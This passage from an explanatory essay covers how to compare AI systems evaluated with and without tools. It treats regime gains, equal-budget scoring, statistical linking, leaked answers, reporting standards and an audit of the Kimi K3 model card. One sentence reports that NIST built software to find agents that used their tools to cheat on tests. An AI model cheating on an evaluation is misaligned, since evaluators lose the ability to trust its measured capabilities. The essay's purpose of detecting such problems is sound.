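Splitting the gain into corrections and new mistakes avoids some of these problems. In the invented data, with tools, A corrected 60 of its 160 wrong answers (37.5%) and got wrong 20 of the 240 questions it had answered correctly (8.3%). B corrected 120 of 240 (50%) and got wrong 20 of 160 (12.5%). Both rates were higher for B. Some answers would have changed from one run to the next even without tools, so the evaluator should calculate the same rates for two tool-closed runs and compare.

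### Equal cost and equal tokens

Tools can raise a score simply because they let the system spend more. An equal-budget comparison asks for each system's best score within the same cost:

*S*(*m*, *r*, *c*) = highest score of *m* in regime *r* at an average cost of at most *c* per question

Suppose that in tool-open runs A scores 70% at $0.40 per question, and B scores 65% at $0.10 with its default settings. If B reasons for longer, its score rises to 71% and its cost to $0.40, so it leads A by one point at equal cost. The evaluator has to run B at the higher setting to find this out. Dividing each score by its cost would not show it, because scores do not necessarily rise in proportion to cost.

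Results from AstaBench, a test of scientific research tasks, show a typical trade-off between score and cost. In Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.0% at an average of $3.54 per problem, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at $1.61, so the better choice depends on the budget. Sometimes one model is clearly the better choice. Kapoor and colleagues found that o4-mini matched GPT-5's 30% on a set of data-analysis tasks at about a fifth of the cost. Both groups plot score against cost and mark the systems that no other system beats on both.

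The same token budget can hold less text for one model than for another, because models divide text into tokens differently. According to Ai2, Opus 4.7 may need up to 1.35 times as many tokens as its predecessor for the same passage. Measuring costs in dollars avoids this problem, but prices change, so the evaluator should record the date. Ai2 also warns that its cost figures reflect differences in harness and tool use as well as the models' prices.

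Scores at several budgets are more informative than a score at one. In the Lean experiment, the agent with every tool had solved nearly half of the problems after 8 steps and improved little after 14, although it could take 24. A limit of 8 would have made it look much weaker, and a limit of 40 would probably have added cost without raising the score. Reading these figures off long runs requires no extra runs, but the figures are approximate because an agent told it has only 8 steps may work differently.

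### Linking scores through shared models or questions

Statistical linking tries to put models on one scale even when they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b))

Here *C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fix both by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

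Linking, which puts scores from different tests on a common scale, requires the tests to overlap. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that they can share either questions or test-takers, and that models can serve as the shared test-takers. Ho and colleagues therefore leave out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

To link regimes, an evaluator can treat the tool-closed and tool-open versions of a test as two benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) similarly treats the new version of a benchmark as a separate test when its published scores shift after a change of method.

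Tools can violate the assumptions behind both kinds of link. Linking through a shared model assumes that the model is equally capable in both regimes, but B may be much better with tools than its closed-book knowledge suggests. Linking through a shared question assumes that the question is equally difficult in both, but search can turn an obscure fact into an easy lookup.

In the 400-question example, using a separate slope for each regime lets the formula fit all four scores of A and B exactly, by giving the tool-open test a slope 0.28 times that of the tool-closed one. The interaction is still there, but it now looks like a property of the tool-open test, which seems to separate models poorly, rather than a difference in how much the systems gain from tools.

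A third model, C, has a tool-closed score of 50%. The formula predicts that it will score 67.5% with tools, but it scores 60%. This gap is larger than the usual sampling error for 400 questions, so a single capability scale doesn't describe these systems well.

Other checks help when there is more data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) removes each of its 12 models in turn and refits the scale to see whether the estimated difficulties change. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits a set of well-covered benchmarks first, so that recent ones with few scores can't distort the scale.

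A linked score can also hide differences between configurations. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the method of Ho and colleagues to 41 benchmarks. Its published table gives GPT-5.5 the same score, 158.63, at low and very high reasoning effort, and gives GPT-5.4 Pro the same score through the API and in the web app. This is reasonable for tracking progress over several years, the index's main purpose, but it means the index cannot be used to measure the effect of a setting. Some of the outside scores the index uses also come from different harnesses.

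### Leaked answers and unknown settings

All these methods use the scores, so any error in the scores affects their results. Suppose 20 of B's 260 correct tool-open answers came from a leaked answer key, and B would otherwise have got those questions wrong. Its real tool-open score is then 60%. The table compares the results with and without the leak.

| Measure | With the leak | Without it |
|---|---|---|
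| A's tool-open lead | 5 points | 10 points |
| Interaction | −15 points | −10 points |
| B's share of headroom | 41.7% | 33.3% |

It is impossible to tell from the 1,600 marks which column is right, and adding questions only narrows the margin of error around the wrong value. Correcting the score requires a rerun with the leak blocked.

Unknown settings are harder to correct for. If B's provider may have given it a hidden calculator in the tool-closed runs, and the calculator could only have helped, then B's true tool-closed score is at most 40% and its regime gain is at least 25 points. An evaluator can sometimes state a limit like this, but a single adjusted score would be a guess. If the settings of two published results are unknown, rescaling the scores cannot make them comparable.

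### One number or several

Averaging the two regimes gives A 65% and B 52.5%, a 12.5-point lead that doesn't occur in either regime. The average is more misleading when the ranking differs between regimes. If B had scored 75% with tools, it would have beaten A by 5 points there, but A would still lead by 7.5 points on average.

Liu reports that adding a self-reflection step to a tool-using agent lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter version by the same amount. The average effect is zero, which would hide both changes. These figures come from single runs and their exact match is a coincidence, since the drop for the smaller model was 0.040 over ten seeds. Even so, the results would lead to opposite decisions about using the step with each model.

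A weighted average makes sense when the evaluator knows how often people will use each regime. If a company expects 80% of its requests to run with tools, A's weighted score is 68% and B's is 60%. If B scored 75% in the tool-open regime, the two would tie at 68%, and a slightly different mix of requests would put one ahead. A buyer with a different mix needs the separate scores to repeat the calculation.

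For most comparisons of tools, retrieval and memory, the evaluator should publish one score per regime, with the paired margin of error for each difference. A single score is enough when the interaction is too small to affect the decision and the margin is narrow enough to confirm this.

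## Reporting the settings and judging a published comparison

A score for each regime and a margin of error aren't enough for a reader to repeat a comparison, or to tell whether something other than the models caused the difference. The evaluator also needs to publish the full settings list for each score, how often each system called its tools, how many runs hit a limit, and what searches and stored memories added to the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recommend reporting call frequency beside accuracy, along with how stable the comparison is across several wordings.

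Excluding problems can easily change a close result. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 334 of 477 problems scores 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

Corrections should cover the description of the test as well as the scores. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described a change to BenchCAD's grading that the published runs didn't use. Anyone who followed the original description would have graded the answers differently from Anthropic.

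### A completed report

In this invented example, a tester runs systems A and B once on each of 400 questions in each regime, then finds leaked answers in the search logs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tester and dates | University group, 2–6 November 2026, no funding from either developer |
| Systems | A (1 October version) and B (15 September version), each through its developer's API with safeguards on |
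| Harness | The same public harness for both, version 2.3 |
| Tool-closed regime | No tools in the request, no tool entries in any response |
| Tool-open regime | Web search and Python, up to 20 calls and 100,000 tokens per question |
| Memory | New conversation for each question, no stored memories |
| Exclusions | None |
| Tool-open runs with a call | A 62%, B 91% |
| Tool-open runs stopped by a limit | A 4, B 38, all counted as wrong |
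| Leaked answers | 5 questions for A and 22 for B, all rerun with the pages blocked; A stayed at 70%, B fell from 65% to 61% |
| Tool-closed scores | A 60%, B 40%, difference 20 ± 5 points |
| Tool-open scores | A 70%, B 61%, difference 9 ± 5 points |
| Interaction | −11 ± 6 points |
| Unknown | Any system prompt that either developer adds |
| Attached files | Prompts, blocklist, and the mark and call count for every run |

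A careful reader would accept A's tool-closed lead but not its tool-open lead. The tool-open lead is nine points, or 36 questions, and limits stopped B on 38, which readers outside the project can know only from the row on limits. Higher limits might have erased the lead, so the tester should raise them and run the tool-open regime again.

### Reporting standards and what they omit

NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance called AI 800-2 in January 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends considering results for individual questions as well as totals, and treats the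 release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make transcripts a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety. When they tested customer-service agents, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which they found by reading transcripts and could not have seen in the final scores.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a joint document from ten governments, draws on the UK AI Security Institute's advice on getting the best performance from a model. The network advises evaluators to keep full logs, including the model's interactions with its environment, and to record the model version, provider, exact code version and whether safeguards were on. It also advises them to turn off internet access where the test doesn't need it. However, the document excludes tests of agents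 and tool use, referring readers to the NIST draft and other guides. Its list of settings covers sampling, reasoning effort, provider and safeguards, but not persistent memory.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format for evaluation records that stores who ran a test, how they accessed the model, the settings and the results. The record marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in defaults. For agents, it also includes the configuration of the tools and the test environment, and an optional file can hold every tool call. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to flag results that lack the basic information needed to rerun the test.

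Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a simpler format for scores on model pages. The format requires only the dataset, the task and the score. Tool use goes in an optional free-text note, such as "no-tools".

| Format | Tools | Retrieval | Persistent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Configuration, with optional call logs | Through the tool records | No block of its own |
| Evaluation Cards, rerun check | Harness, plan and limits for agent tests | No separate field | No separate field |
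| Hugging Face | Optional note | Optional note | Optional note |

The check in Evaluation Cards has an important gap, because an agent result can pass it by stating the temperature, output length, harness, plan and limits without listing the tools separately. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind both projects, also asks developers to disclose how the harness handles context, but doesn't name tools, retrieval or memory among its items.

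Few published results meet these modest requirements. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of 50,461 results lacked at least one basic field, and no agent result included its plan or limits. They had results from both the developer and an outside tester for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outside testers filled in 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers filled in 0.0%.

Developers probably disclose more than the zero suggests. It counts only what reached a database, and developers often put their settings in prose or footnotes. Anthropic's cards, for instance, list the tools and token limit for Humanity's Last Exam. But a reader comparing dozens of models is unlikely to search that many documents, and so will probably still miss the settings.

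Outside checks are also rare, with only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs having results from more than one party. Among 181 sets of results reported by different organisations for the same measure, 94 differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these disagreements may be due to chance on small benchmarks.

### An audit of the Kimi K3 table

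Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, released Kimi K3 in summer 2026. The model card, *Kimi K3*, includes a table comparing it with two Claude models, two GPT models and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. The table below gives the card's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, in percent, with the settings that a reader can establish from that card and Anthropic's cards.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Tools and token limit | Blocklist | Tester |
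|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 43.5 | 56.0 | Not in the table | Not in the table | Moonshot |
| Claude Fable 5, with fallback | 53.3 | 63.0 | Not in the table | Not in the table | Not in the table |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 58.0 | Not in the table | Not in the table | Not in the table |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | Search, page fetching, code execution and programmatic calls; one million tokens | Published | Anthropic |
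| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | Not in the table | Not in the table | OpenAI |

Moonshot's cells contain unlabeled pairs of numbers. Opus 4.8's pair matches the scores in Anthropic's cards, and GPT-5.5's matches the figures that Anthropic took from OpenAI's published results. The first number is therefore the score without tools, and the second is the score with tools. The matches also suggest that Moonshot copied both pairs, which would mean that at least three companies ran the tests behind this row.

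Kimi K3 trails Opus 4.8 by 6.3 points without tools but by only 1.9 with them. Tools may help Kimi K3 more, or Moonshot may have given it better tools, a larger budget or a shorter blocklist. The with-tools scores therefore support only a claim about the systems as configured, and readers need each developer's tool list to know those configurations. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 58.0 doesn't support even this claim without that list and a named tester.

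All the scores in the Fable 5 column measure a product rather than a single model, because Opus 4.8 answers some of the questions. Artificial Analysis saw this fallback in about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly science questions, while Anthropic reports it in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions. Moonshot deserves credit for putting "w/ fallback" in the column heading, where readers will see it.

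GPQA Diamond comes closest to a like-for-like comparison. The *Kimi K3* footnotes classify it as a single-step task, and Epoch AI found that developers' scores on this benchmark match independent runs, so it matters less who ran the test. But all six systems scored between 91.0% and 94.1%, a range of about six questions out of 198, which is too small for the benchmark to separate them.

The no-tools scores on Humanity's Last Exam also allow like-for-like comparisons between models other than Fable 5, as long as the gap is too large to be explained by differences in grading. Opus 4.8's 6.3-point lead over Kimi K3 is probably large enough, but GPT-5.6 Sol's one-point lead over Kimi K3 is too small, since sampling error alone gives a margin of about two points.

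Several rows of image questions also have paired scores, apparently without and with Python. On CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Opus 4.8 by 84.6 to 80.5 without tools and trails it by 89.1 to 89.9 with them. If Moonshot ran both models with the same Python tool, this row supports like-for-like claims both with and without tools. If it copied some of the scores, the with-tools scores are another comparison of configurations.

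DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, has one score per model, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0, Kimi K3 at 67.5 and Opus 4.8 at 59.0. Tabbit (2026), a site that summarises benchmark reports, lists Kimi Code, Claude Code and Codex as the harnesses in Moonshot's technical report. If each company's models ran in that company's harness, the row supports a claim about the finished products but not about the models alone. GLM-5.2's score of 46.2 supports neither claim unless the reader knows which harness the model ran in. The table alone also supports neither claim for CritPt and AA-LCR, two reasoning tests, because it gives only a single number in each cell, with no regime or tester.

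By autumn, neither Claude column in the comparison showed the latest model of its kind, because Anthropic had published cards for Claude Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

### The case against full disclosure

The best reason to withhold logs is that publishing them can spoil the test. A transcript of a search task reveals the question, the model's reasoning and often the right answer. Owners of private tests also worry about the logs that a model's provider keeps. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rule would have exposed its private questions. Epoch AI adds that developers' own APIs often have weaker data-security guarantees than other hosts do. A tester with private questions may therefore choose a host that runs the model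 less faithfully.

Harnesses are also commercially valuable, and a company that publishes its own lets competitors copy it. Publishing details of safeguards could help people get around them. These are good reasons to keep code private, but not to withhold the list of tools, the limits or the number of calls. A developer can also publish a second score from a public harness so that others can reproduce it.

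Records are cheap to keep but can take a lot of work to publish. A test with 4,800 runs of 50,000 tokens each would produce about one gigabyte of logs, which would cost almost nothing to store, but redacting them at five minutes per run would take a person 400 hours. Reuel and colleagues argue that long mandatory forms discourage people from reporting at all, and both their system and that of Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records. However, missing records can be expensive to replace. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra expense of agent tests.

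Evaluators should keep full logs even if they never publish them, because newer analysis tools may find problems that the first review missed. NIST's AI centre built software to search its old transcripts for agents that had used their tools to cheat.

A log with all the text removed can still list the question number, regime, mark, calls to each tool, tokens used and reason for stopping. Readers can then recalculate the scores, paired margins and call frequencies, but they can't check for leaked answers, because that requires the search queries and pages, which often reveal the question.

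An outside auditor can make that check under a confidentiality agreement. If 1% of runs contain a leak, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample that size can catch a widespread problem but can't settle a close ranking, since a one-point lead on 400 questions depends on only four answers. For a close result, the auditor should read every run in which one system succeeded and the other failed.
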